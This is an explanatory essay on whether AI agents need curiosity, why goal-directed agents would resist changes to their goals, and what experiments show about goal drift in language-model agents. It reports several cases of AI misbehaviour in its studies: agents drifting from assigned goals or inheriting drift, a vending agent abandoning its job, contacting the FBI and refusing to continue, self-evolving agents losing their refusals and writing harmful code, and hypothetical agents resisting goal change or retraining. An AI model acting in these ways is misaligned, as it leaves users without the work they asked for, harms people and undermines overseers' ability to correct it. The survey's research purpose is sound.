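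In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone offers to rebuild it to pursue happiness instead. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend some resources on being happy and so make fewer cubes. Since it chooses by the number of cubes, it declines. A person should refuse a pill that would make her obsessed with titanium cubes for the same reason, even though her later self would beg to stay that way.

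In Pettigrew's terms, the AI gives no weight to its future self. But it protects its goal only as a means of getting cubes. By the same reasoning, if a trustworthy stranger offered to make more cubes than the AI ever could in exchange for the AI adopting a different goal, it should accept.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found agent designs for which it fails. In one of their models, an agent's utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of the scores. At each step, the agent chooses an action and its next utility function.

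Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its score is its reward, which depends on making legal moves and winning. The agent discovers a bug in the program that reads its moves. If it types a certain command, its utility function will return 1 forever, whatever happens on the board. Suppose the agent would average 0.6 per step if it played on, and would stop playing if it used the command. Its choice depends on how it calculates the value of the future:

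| How the agent scores the future | Playing on | Using the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function, taking into account that it would stop playing | 0.6 | 0 | Plays on |
| By whichever utility function it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 | Uses the command |
| By its present utility function, assuming it would play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |

An agent that scores the future by its future utility function is easily tempted to use the command, and afterwards it only has to make sure that nobody changes it back. An agent that ignores how the command would affect its own play has no reason to use it or avoid it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function. They prove that such an agent keeps behaving as its original goal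 requires, even if it could make any change at any moment. It can still accept useful changes, such as one that makes its program run faster.

Herd and colleagues describe a human version of the choice, in which you are offered a device that would keep you in ecstasy for the rest of your life. It would have no side effects and would switch off just long enough for you to eat and look after yourself. You should accept it if you choose by the total pleasure ahead of you, but refuse it if you choose by whether you will achieve your present goals, because you would stop caring about them.

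They are not fully convinced that judging by present goals would protect a real agent. To judge this way, the agent has to predict what the world would be like after each possible action, which takes a great deal of computation. People seem to make such predictions for only some of their decisions and otherwise rely on stored values, which can attach to ideas as broad as "doing rewarding new things". Someone who has enjoyed many new pleasures may therefore find the device attractive immediately, without asking what it would do to her other goals.

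This is the most direct way a liking for novelty could lead to a deliberate change of goals, although Herd and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. As a possible remedy, they suggest an agent could use stored values to guide its thoughts but make a full prediction before acting, especially before altering its own motivations.

The proof also doesn't cover ordinary learning. In the framework of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that updates its stored values as it learns is still following the same policy, so its learning doesn't count as self-modification. An agent could refuse every offer to rewrite its goals and still undergo the motivation drift that Herd and colleagues describe, because that drift happens without the agent making a decision about it.

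### Exploring without being curious

An agent that guards its goals still needs to find things out. It can decide when to explore by calculating the value of information, as the woman in the restaurant might before ordering a dish she hasn't tried.

Suppose a lever pays 0.6 on every pull. There is also a new lever, which has a probability of 0.3 of paying 1 every time and otherwise never pays. One pull reveals which kind it is. That pull earns 0.3 on average, so it costs the agent 0.3 compared with the lever it knows. If the new lever turns out to be good, the agent gains 0.4 on every later pull, and if not, it goes back to the old one. With n pulls left, the expected totals are:

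staying with the known lever = 0.6n

trying the new lever first = 0.3 + 0.72 × (n − 1)

The 0.72 is the agent's expected reward from each later pull, since it has a 0.3 chance of earning 1 and a 0.7 chance of earning 0.6. Trying the new lever is better only when n is greater than 3.5, which means the agent needs at least four pulls left.

A novelty bonus gives a different answer. Suppose the agent also receives 0.5 for the first pull of any new lever:

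| Pulls left | Known lever only | New lever first | New lever first, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 | 7.28 |

Both agents try the new lever when they have ten pulls left, but the agent with the bonus still tries it on its last pull. It gives up 0.3 on average by doing so, and has no pulls left in which to use what it learns.

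The same calculation can include the risk that the agent's goal changes. Suppose pulling the new lever might alter the agent so that it never again earned anything by its present standards. With ten pulls left, trying the lever is worth 0.3 + 6.48 × (1 − risk), compared with 6 for staying, so the agent should accept a risk of up to about 12 per cent. However many pulls remain, it should never accept a risk above one in six, because at that level each later pull is worth 0.72 × 5/6 = 0.6 on average, the same as staying. A capable agent would therefore accept some risk of being changed, but would require a larger expected gain as the risk grew. To do this it must be able to estimate the risk, which is hard for an experience it has never had.

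### Can a calculation replace an instinct?

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of the most important discoveries in advance, and a curious person might find treasure by digging in an odd-looking patch of ground for no particular reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already have a rough sense of what is worth investigating. They are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about their hand still being attached to their wrist. An AI could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful, and adopt a policy of checking every strange noise and digging up odd patches when digging takes little effort.

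They add that human curiosity is poorly matched to what is useful. Students tend to enjoy the story that Thor throws lightning bolts and find the physics of lightning boring, although the physics is far more valuable. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt what people enjoy to modern science, whereas an AI could adjust its policy as soon as the evidence changed.

In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares makes a related distinction between three things people call "curiosity": a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and behaviour that helps them understand the world, such as noticing a surprise and pursuing it until they can explain it. A capable AI will need the behaviour, but it won't necessarily have the drive, or value finding things out when the knowledge is useless to it.

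Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI without the drive would want to acquire it. They compare acquiring it to taking a drug that makes a person delighted whenever she opens a car door. She already opens car doors when she needs to, so the drug wouldn't help her buy groceries, and she might end up opening and closing the door all day. An AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would have as little reason to make itself enjoy doing so.

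### Wouldn't it get bored?

In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that boredom is a human feeling, and that an AI with something similar probably wouldn't be bored by the same things. They are responding to the many people who doubt that an intelligent being could make titanium cubes forever.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He also points out that boredom is selective. People don't want to become bored with breathing, or with changing their minds when they see new evidence. But they do become bored with playing the same level of a video game repeatedly, even if the colours on the screen change slightly. Another species might count each new shade as a new game and happily play that level forever.

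Yudkowsky accepts that boredom may have evolved because it made people explore, but says that people now want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. An AI with a simple goal would explore first and then stop. In one example from *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an AI's goal is to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible, and it has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it takes a million years and uses up one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When it no longer expects any worthwhile improvement, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that kind until the end of time.

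The AI behaves like the agent with the levers. Early on, a better recipe would improve a huge number of later cheesecakes, so even a small chance of finding one is worth a lot. By the end of the search, another trial would be expected to lose more than it gains. The AI knows that a person would find its life tedious, but this doesn't affect how much cheesecake it gets.

Some critics reply that boredom is just the tendency to leave an area once it has been searched, which any efficient searcher must have. By that definition, the cheesecake-eater was bored throughout its first million years. But once it has found the best thing available, an agent that calculates the value of information settles down, while an agent that wants novelty for its own sake keeps exploring. Some people in the maze experiment kept exploring even though they knew they had found the most valuable goal, so at least some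 human exploration seems to come from wanting novelty for its own sake.

Other readers of the 2009 essay doubted that people need as much novelty as Yudkowsky says. One pointed out that many people are happy to succeed the same way year after year, and another that plenty of people never tire of bowling. One reader also noted that interest in strawberries comes back if you eat them only every six months. These objections to his description of people are fair, but they don't support the argument that an AI would tire of its goal. If some people can enjoy the same game for a lifetime, intelligence alone evidently doesn't make repetition unbearable.

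### Would an agent remove a curiosity it already had?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But if the AI values discovery for its own sake, discovery is one of the goals by which it judges that change, so the argument for goal preservation can also support keeping the drive.

Suppose an agent values each coin it collects at 1 and each new room it sees at 0.5. These are three ways it might spend a day:

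| How it spends the day | Coins | New rooms | Value by its present goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances coins and rooms as well as possible | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Cares only about coins | 10 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Can't resist an open door | 5 | 9 | 9.5 |

If the agent already balances coins and rooms as well as possible, removing its curiosity would lower the value of its day from 11 to 10.5, because it would lose more value from rooms than it gained from extra coins. If the agent can't resist open doors, it would benefit from weakening the impulse, much as a person who wastes her evenings on videos might block the website while still liking videos. Removing this agent's curiosity altogether would also help, but less.

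So an agent would discard curiosity it valued only as a means if it had something better, and would restrain curiosity that made it act against its own judgement. It would have no reason to discard curiosity it valued for its own sake and could control. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this. They call a switch to the calculation the most likely outcome for an AI that doesn't otherwise prefer to explore in an emotional way. They also accept that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these probably wouldn't resemble human curiosity.

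### Could an agent become capable without curiosity?

An agent that can calculate the value of information is already quite capable. One commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligent AI could use planning to produce curious behaviour, but asks how it would become superintelligent in the first place. The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives give a learner something to improve at when other rewards are scarce.

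*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay, makes the stronger claim that human intelligence comes mainly from a drive for empowerment, which is an agent's ability to influence what happens to it. The essay treats curiosity as one of the means to empowerment and argues that the same drive explains why people enjoy video games. Some researchers want to build machines on this principle. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes a research agenda in which the reward for learning progress drives an agent's whole development.

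Gwern disagrees in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which first appeared as a comment on Soares's post. He argues that curiosity is useful only when the surroundings are unpredictable enough to be worth exploring and the organism can remember what it learns, use it, and live long enough to benefit. Plants meet few of these conditions and aren't curious. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain. Robot cats may not need to play, since an engineer can copy a trained network into every new one.

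Robots can also pool their experience. If a thousand of them each fanatically follow a different theory of the world until it succeeds or fails, the shared network learns from all of them, even though no single robot is curious. The robots also might not need to explore much, because they can learn from the enormous amount of video of people doing foolish things. Gwern also notes that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, became very capable although its designers built in no drives such as curiosity.

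GPT-4 is good evidence that an AI can become capable without a built-in curiosity reward. It is weaker evidence that curiosity is unnecessary, because GPT-4 learned from text written by curious people who had already done the exploring. An AI that had to discover things nobody had written down would have less of this help. It would still have more than one way to explore, including Gwern's fleet of fanatics.

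Some forum writers take a view between these two. They would give an AI an inborn tendency to boredom during its "childhood" and then let it fade to zero, because by then the AI would have learned better ways of deciding when to try something new. If the tendency fades before the AI has learned them, the AI may do worse, as the agents in Montezuma's Revenge did when their bonus faded on a fixed schedule. If curiosity has become an end in itself by the time the designers switch off the bonus, the AI may keep valuing discovery without it.

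### Can an agent think its way to a new goal?

The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent knows its goal. People often don't know theirs, and many revise their aims after thinking about them. Soldiers have died for a cause, and ascetics have given up nearly every pleasure they evolved to want. Some writers infer that intelligence itself lets an agent question and replace its goals.

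These examples don't establish that. A soldier who values his country more than his life may have held both values all along, and the war forced him to choose between them. An ascetic may have learned that pleasure doesn't satisfy him for long, and so found a better way to reach a goal he already had. To reject a goal, a person needs a reason that matters to him, and that reason usually comes from something else he cares about.

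The argument is stronger for an agent whose goals are unclear or in conflict. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* applies it to a hypothetical successor to today's language models. The developers of this AI have trained it to think carefully about what users ask for, resolve ambiguities, and work out which larger purpose a task serves. The essay argues that the AI could easily extend this reasoning to itself and ask why it follows instructions at all. It might then conclude that the user's request was never its highest goal.

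One objection is that training has made such a model so inclined to follow instructions that it is hard to see how reasoning alone could lead it to do otherwise. That may be right for a model with one dominant aim. But suppose an AI that writes advertisements has also learned to avoid harming people. If it becomes convinced that some of its advertisements do harm, it has to decide which aim comes first, and its decision may surprise its developers. Its aims need not have changed, because training never settled which one takes priority. An AI that liked to follow every interesting question would probably notice this conflict sooner.

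### When knowledge is the only goal

Curiosity can't distract an agent from its goal if curiosity is the goal. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has studied such agents, which he calls knowledge-seeking. Everitt and colleagues give the utility function of one of them, in slightly adapted form, as:

utility = 1 − probability the agent gave in advance to everything it has observed

Suppose the agent thinks a box is equally likely to contain a red ball or a blue one. Either colour has a probability of 0.5, so opening the box gives a utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Looking at a wall that appears exactly as expected gives a utility of 0. In a world without chance, this rewards learning. But if the agent can toss a coin, ten tosses will produce a sequence with a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a utility above 0.999, though the agent has learned nothing. This is another case of the noisy-TV problem,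 which a later version of the agent avoids by maximising expected information gain.

Omohundro's argument applies to these agents as well. A knowledge-seeking agent would refuse to become a cube-maker, because a cube-maker stops learning once further knowledge no longer helps it make cubes. The knowledge-seeking agent would also have a reason to survive, since it can't learn anything once it is destroyed. Its behaviour would keep changing as it lost interest in one subject after another, but its goal would stay the same.

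However, an agent with this goal can run out of things to learn. An agent that starts with eight equally likely theories of the world can expect to gain at most three bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of the eight. After that, it has no reason to prefer one action over another. An agent with a richer set of theories would take longer to reach this point, and in the real world it might never get there.

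### How much exploring is too much?

An agent that explores thoroughly runs a serious risk of being destroyed. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. Most research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that an agent with the guarantee will almost certainly end up either destroyed or unable to do very much.

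This is because the agent has the guarantee only if it keeps trying everything. A door may have led nowhere a thousand times, but in some possible world it leads to great rewards on the next attempt, or on the ten-thousandth. An agent that gave up on the door for good would miss them, so it wouldn't have the guarantee. The agent must also keep trying dangerous things, such as jumping off a cliff. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500.

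The agent can escape this only if it has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anyone who can act freely in the real world can also come to harm. They give the example of mental hospitals, which have to worry even about pens. An agent stuck in a trap still satisfies the guarantee, since nobody could do better from there.

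The proof assumes that the agent can't secure nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that could might stop exploring. The proof applies to any event that can be defined by what the agent does and observes, not only to destruction. For example, if the agent keeps getting chances to press a button that lets someone retrain it, it will eventually press the button or lose the ability to.

The problem remains even if curiosity fades. Two of the agents with this guarantee explore to gain information, as Orseau's do, and they explore less and less as they learn. But they never stop entirely, and over unlimited time even rare experiments are enough to cause the problem.

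The result gives a capable agent a reason to do without the guarantee. The agent with three pulls left rightly ignores a lever that has a 30 per cent chance of being better. An agent that weighed danger in the same way would leave some dangerous actions untried, and might miss something very good. It could also get help, as an agent called Mentee does. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee to let a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the agents with the stronger guarantee.

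### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Some people hope that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected it to be on humanity's side because a universe with people is more interesting than one without.

This argument has some merit. People are complicated, they keep inventing things, and nobody can study them once they are gone. A knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason not to destroy them before it had learned what it could, just as a biologist has a reason to oppose clearing an unexplored forest.

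The blogger Scott Alexander replied that scientists are very curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. He also thought that an AI might study human happiness for a while, learn what it wanted to know, and move on to something else. Soares responds to the same hope in a footnote to his post, saying that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity.

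Efficiency matters because people use land, energy and materials that the AI could use to study other things. Suppose it gains 5 bits of information a day from watching people, and this figure halves every year as they become more predictable. If using the same resources for telescopes would give it a steady 1 bit a day, telescopes would be the better choice within three years. People might stay interesting for much longer, but they would have to remain more informative than every alternative, including clouds, the arrangement of pebbles on a beach, and computer programs that produce endless complicated patterns.

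How a curious AI would treat people also depends on its type of curiosity. An AI rewarded for prediction errors might ignore people and watch static. One rewarded for novelty might prefer to see people in circumstances nobody has lived through, many of which would be terrible. Even an AI that always had more to learn from people could learn as much from a famine as from a festival, and it would need a separate concern for their welfare to prefer the festival.

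## Do today's language-model agents drift, and is novelty the cause?

Researchers have begun to measure how well today's AI agents keep to a goal over long tasks. Most of these agents use a language model, a network that predicts text. A program turns the model into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a search engine or a trading account, and showing it the results. Before each action, the model reads its context, which contains its standing instructions (the system prompt) and a history of the task so far. In most of the experiments, the network doesn't change, so any drift must come from the context.

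### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage shares for a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as keeping its portfolio companies' emissions low. At each step, which represented three months, the agent saw new prices and could buy or sell. Some shares suited its goal, and others suited a competing goal, such as making a profit.

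The researchers then tried to draw the agents away from their goal over 30 steps. News articles praised rival funds, investors sent emails complaining about the strategy, and unrelated technical questions interrupted the work. If an agent started to drift, it received news articles praising its new direction. No message told the agent outright to change its goal. The researchers calculated:

drift = share of budget spent on suitable shares without pressure − share spent on them under pressure

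An agent that spends 80 per cent of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and negative results count as 0.

When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most in the profit version. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal. The messages also worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. The agents may therefore have been weighing a loosely stated goal against aims they already had.

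In another test, agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to their real goal, low emissions, and then switch back. Even with the stronger prompt, three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already had.

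### Repeating the past

Agents that keep pursuing profit after it has served its purpose seem to have started treating it as a goal in itself. To test whether the distance between the instructions and the decision could explain this instead, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token (a word or piece of a word) repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower than with the profit phase, so distance wasn't the main cause.

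They then restored the messages the agents had received but replaced the agents' own replies with nonsense. The agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies increased. The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began buying some wrong shares when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini.

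Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns in their context, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The nonsense test is also weak because an agent that copies nonsense buys no suitable shares, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal.

Copying is almost the opposite of seeking novelty, because the agent repeats what it has already done. The experiment didn't test novelty itself. The unrelated questions could have distracted the agents, but the researchers always combined them with the other pressures.

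*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports similar influences on agents that write software. Whether these agents kept following an instruction seemed to depend on how well the instruction matched the model's values, how much pressure they faced, and how much context had built up.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents' goal was profit, but the messages pressed them to protect the environment instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted but the newer models hardly did.

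The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Each model received the 30-step history and continued for another ten steps. The researchers scored the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable shares − money in unsuitable shares) / total budget

With 80 per cent of the budget in suitable shares and 20 per cent in unsuitable ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. An agent can bring the score back to zero by replacing the unsuitable shares with suitable ones.

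Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted when starting from scratch. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but some of them named the right goal but did not fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the history included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps.

Copying would explain why a model can resist pressure but still go wrong when its context contains mistakes. An agent that trades correctly from the start fills its context with examples of correct trading, so copying its past actions keeps it trading correctly. After the takeover, it copies GPT-4o mini's mistakes instead. Models can also continue their own earlier behavior after their instructions change. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps,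 Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit.

Some of the inherited drift probably came from a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that its budget included the shares it already held. How a model handles conflicting instructions explains less of the drift. In a separate test, the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user asked for low emissions. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than most models did, but it still inherited the drift.

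The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. The score measures only adherence to that goal, so treating the sickest first counts as drift even though many people would prefer it.

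Menon and colleagues left out unrelated requests from coworkers because, in early tests, these often led to long exchanges but added little drift. That looks like distraction rather than goal change. But the tests were preliminary, and the agents may have replied because a coworker asked, not because the requests were new.

### When the vending machine fails

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a longer job with no competing goal. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with $476. The one person who tried the task finished with $844.

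Most failures began when the agent received an email giving a delivery date, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and tried to restock too early. When this failed, it could have waited, but it often did something irrelevant instead. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier an ultimatum that expired in one second.

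These agents abandoned their job because they believed something false. The woman in the restaurant would do the same if she gave up her noodles after misreading a health warning.

The agents could keep only about the latest 30,000 tokens in their context, although they could save notes elsewhere. Lost memory doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. An agent could still have failed because it lost one crucial fact.

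Many agents also became less active over time. One model, o3-mini, spent long periods just waiting for the next day, and GPT-4o mini did the same when the researchers removed the daily fee. A craving for novelty probably doesn't explain this apparent boredom, because an agent that craved novelty would more likely try a new product or supplier than do nothing.

Backlund and Petersson didn't vary how repetitive the work was, so they didn't test whether habituation caused the idleness. Researchers could test this by moving an idle agent to a new town with new products and leaving everything else the same. If habituation was the cause, the agent should start working again. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions a later version of the simulation that lasts a simulated year, which would leave plenty of time for boredom to appear.

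Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, reports what looks like a much larger effect of memory. Agents played puzzle games while a separate program stored a plan for them. In the steps that counted, they never departed from the stored plan, but they departed from it every time when Arjmandi removed the store.

But without the store, the agents were scored against a plan they had never seen, so there was little reason to expect them to follow it. The result also rests on only two usable runs without the store, and no agent completed a level. Still, it illustrates a practical problem. The software around a model often summarises or discards earlier steps to save space, which can cause mistakes (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026, *The Horizon Gap*).

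### Do agents investigate surprises?

If novelty strongly attracted language-model agents, they would at least look into surprising things they came across. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting a task's complete solution where the agent would probably find it, for example in a file called "solution". They counted how often agents came across the solution and how often the agents then opened or used it.

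| Type of task | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Working at a computer's command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks with email, notes and calendars | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues call this a lack of environmental curiosity. In the command-line tasks, one model opened the solution in 11 per cent of runs when it reasoned briefly and in 37 per cent when it reasoned at length. Removing a special tool for editing files roughly doubled how often agents investigated. The researchers suspect that agents with a familiar tool fall back on a routine. Training a model on a narrow range of tasks also made it less likely to open the solution, although it got better at those tasks on the first try.

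An agent might also leave the file alone because using it would be cheating. The effect of longer reasoning is some evidence against this, since more thought should give an agent more chance to notice that it was cheating. The test also measures only one kind of curiosity. The solution was useful for the task, so even an agent that cared only about the value of information should have opened it. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would give up anything to see something new but useless.

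Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to tell whether an agent seeks information out of curiosity or because the information is useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored, but they could have wanted to know this because it would help with their task.

### Rewarding a language model for novelty

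Developers can also reward novelty directly while training a language model. Models often learn mathematics by attempting many solutions and earning a reward when the final answer is right. They tend to settle too early on one kind of solution, and a novelty bonus can keep them trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first considered counting how often a model had produced similar solutions. This didn't work well, because their method put most solutions into the same few groups, so it could hardly tell them apart. They then rewarded the model for writing solutions that it considered unlikely itself:

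bonus = average of −log(probability of each token)

The bonus is 0.69 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave every token a probability of 0.1. The bonus was capped at a fraction of the ordinary reward to stop the model from earning a large bonus for strange but wrong answers.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and the bonus for surprise is capped at a quarter of the reward's size. With the bonus at full weight, a surprising right answer scores at most 1.25 and a surprising wrong answer at most −0.75, so the model can't do better by choosing a surprising wrong answer over an ordinary right one.

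The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different schedules for the bonus:

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls steadily | 48.7 |
| Falls along a smooth curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

A constant bonus lowered the score on one test from 87.3 to 85.1 but raised scores on others, and the average didn't fall. In the main experiment, the model with the bonus learned more slowly at first but later overtook the model without one. Dropping the bonus abruptly did no harm here, whereas agents in Montezuma's Revenge got worse as their bonus faded. Right answers to the mathematics problems were probably common enough for the model to keep learning from them once the bonus was gone.

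Without a cap or a similar safeguard, rewarding novelty could do more harm. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise itself. The method in *ExTra* (2026) prevents this by giving the novelty bonus only for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones.

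*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct solutions, but measures how unlikely they are according to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The bonus helped the model recover its ability to try an approach and abandon it, but the model did less direct calculation and checking.

These experiments measured how well models reason, so they can't show whether a model trained this way would prefer unfamiliar tasks or neglect a user's goal. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the bonus and one without, and offer both a choice between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If only the copy trained with the bonus gave up reward to do the unfamiliar tasks, the bonus would have created a preference for novelty that lasted after the bonus ended.

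### Is variety the same as curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling such methods curiosity. The bonus that Dai and colleagues used depends on how unusual the model's own text is, not on whether the model has learned anything about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues make the same objection to drawing many different answers from a model, since doing so doesn't change the model.

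They argue that a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions it expects to learn from, and keep what it has learned after its context is gone. Suppose a program keeps crashing, and the cause is either a full disk or a bad password. A curious agent would first run the test that best distinguishes the two causes, rather than produce variety by trying ten random repairs.

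One objection is that language models already learn from their context, since their predictions often improve as they read more. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the prospect of learning doesn't determine what the model does next, and that the improvement is lost once the context is gone. They suggest offering an agent several actions that are equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one.

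Their definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of curiosity. The people who kept wandering through the random part of the picture maze were probably looking for new pictures more than for knowledge, so they might not count as curious under it. Likewise, novelty could still distract a language-model agent that doesn't meet the definition.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Some agents keep learning from their work, which gives their behaviour more opportunity to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent that worked through a set of software repairs three times and saved the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies in its context. It then produced harmful code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent,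 and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

The agent's behaviour had become less safe, but its network hadn't changed, so deleting the saved strategies would restore the original agent.

Saved experience can also teach an agent bad shortcuts. In one example, a customer-service agent learned that refunds led to good ratings and began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. In another, a medical agent told a gunshot victim to try deep breathing. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past success pointed to a harmful action, and leading models took that action more than 60 per cent of the time. These agents were repeating what had worked before, and the cases didn't test whether they were drawn to novelty.

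Other agents in the study retrained their own networks, so deleting their notes wouldn't undo the change. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model invent coding problems that it can learn from and then train on them. This is closer to curiosity, because the model chooses what to practise. Models trained this way responded less safely to harmful requests, and safety declined gradually in the two that researchers tracked over 200 training steps. After another agent practised using a computer by concentrating on its recent failures, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites.

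Shao and colleagues describe this agent as having forgotten its awareness of risk, which doesn't require any new goal. The results also don't show that choosing its own problems made a model less safe, since any further training on code might make it refuse less often. Researchers could test this by training a second copy for just as long on problems that people chose, then comparing how often each copy refused.
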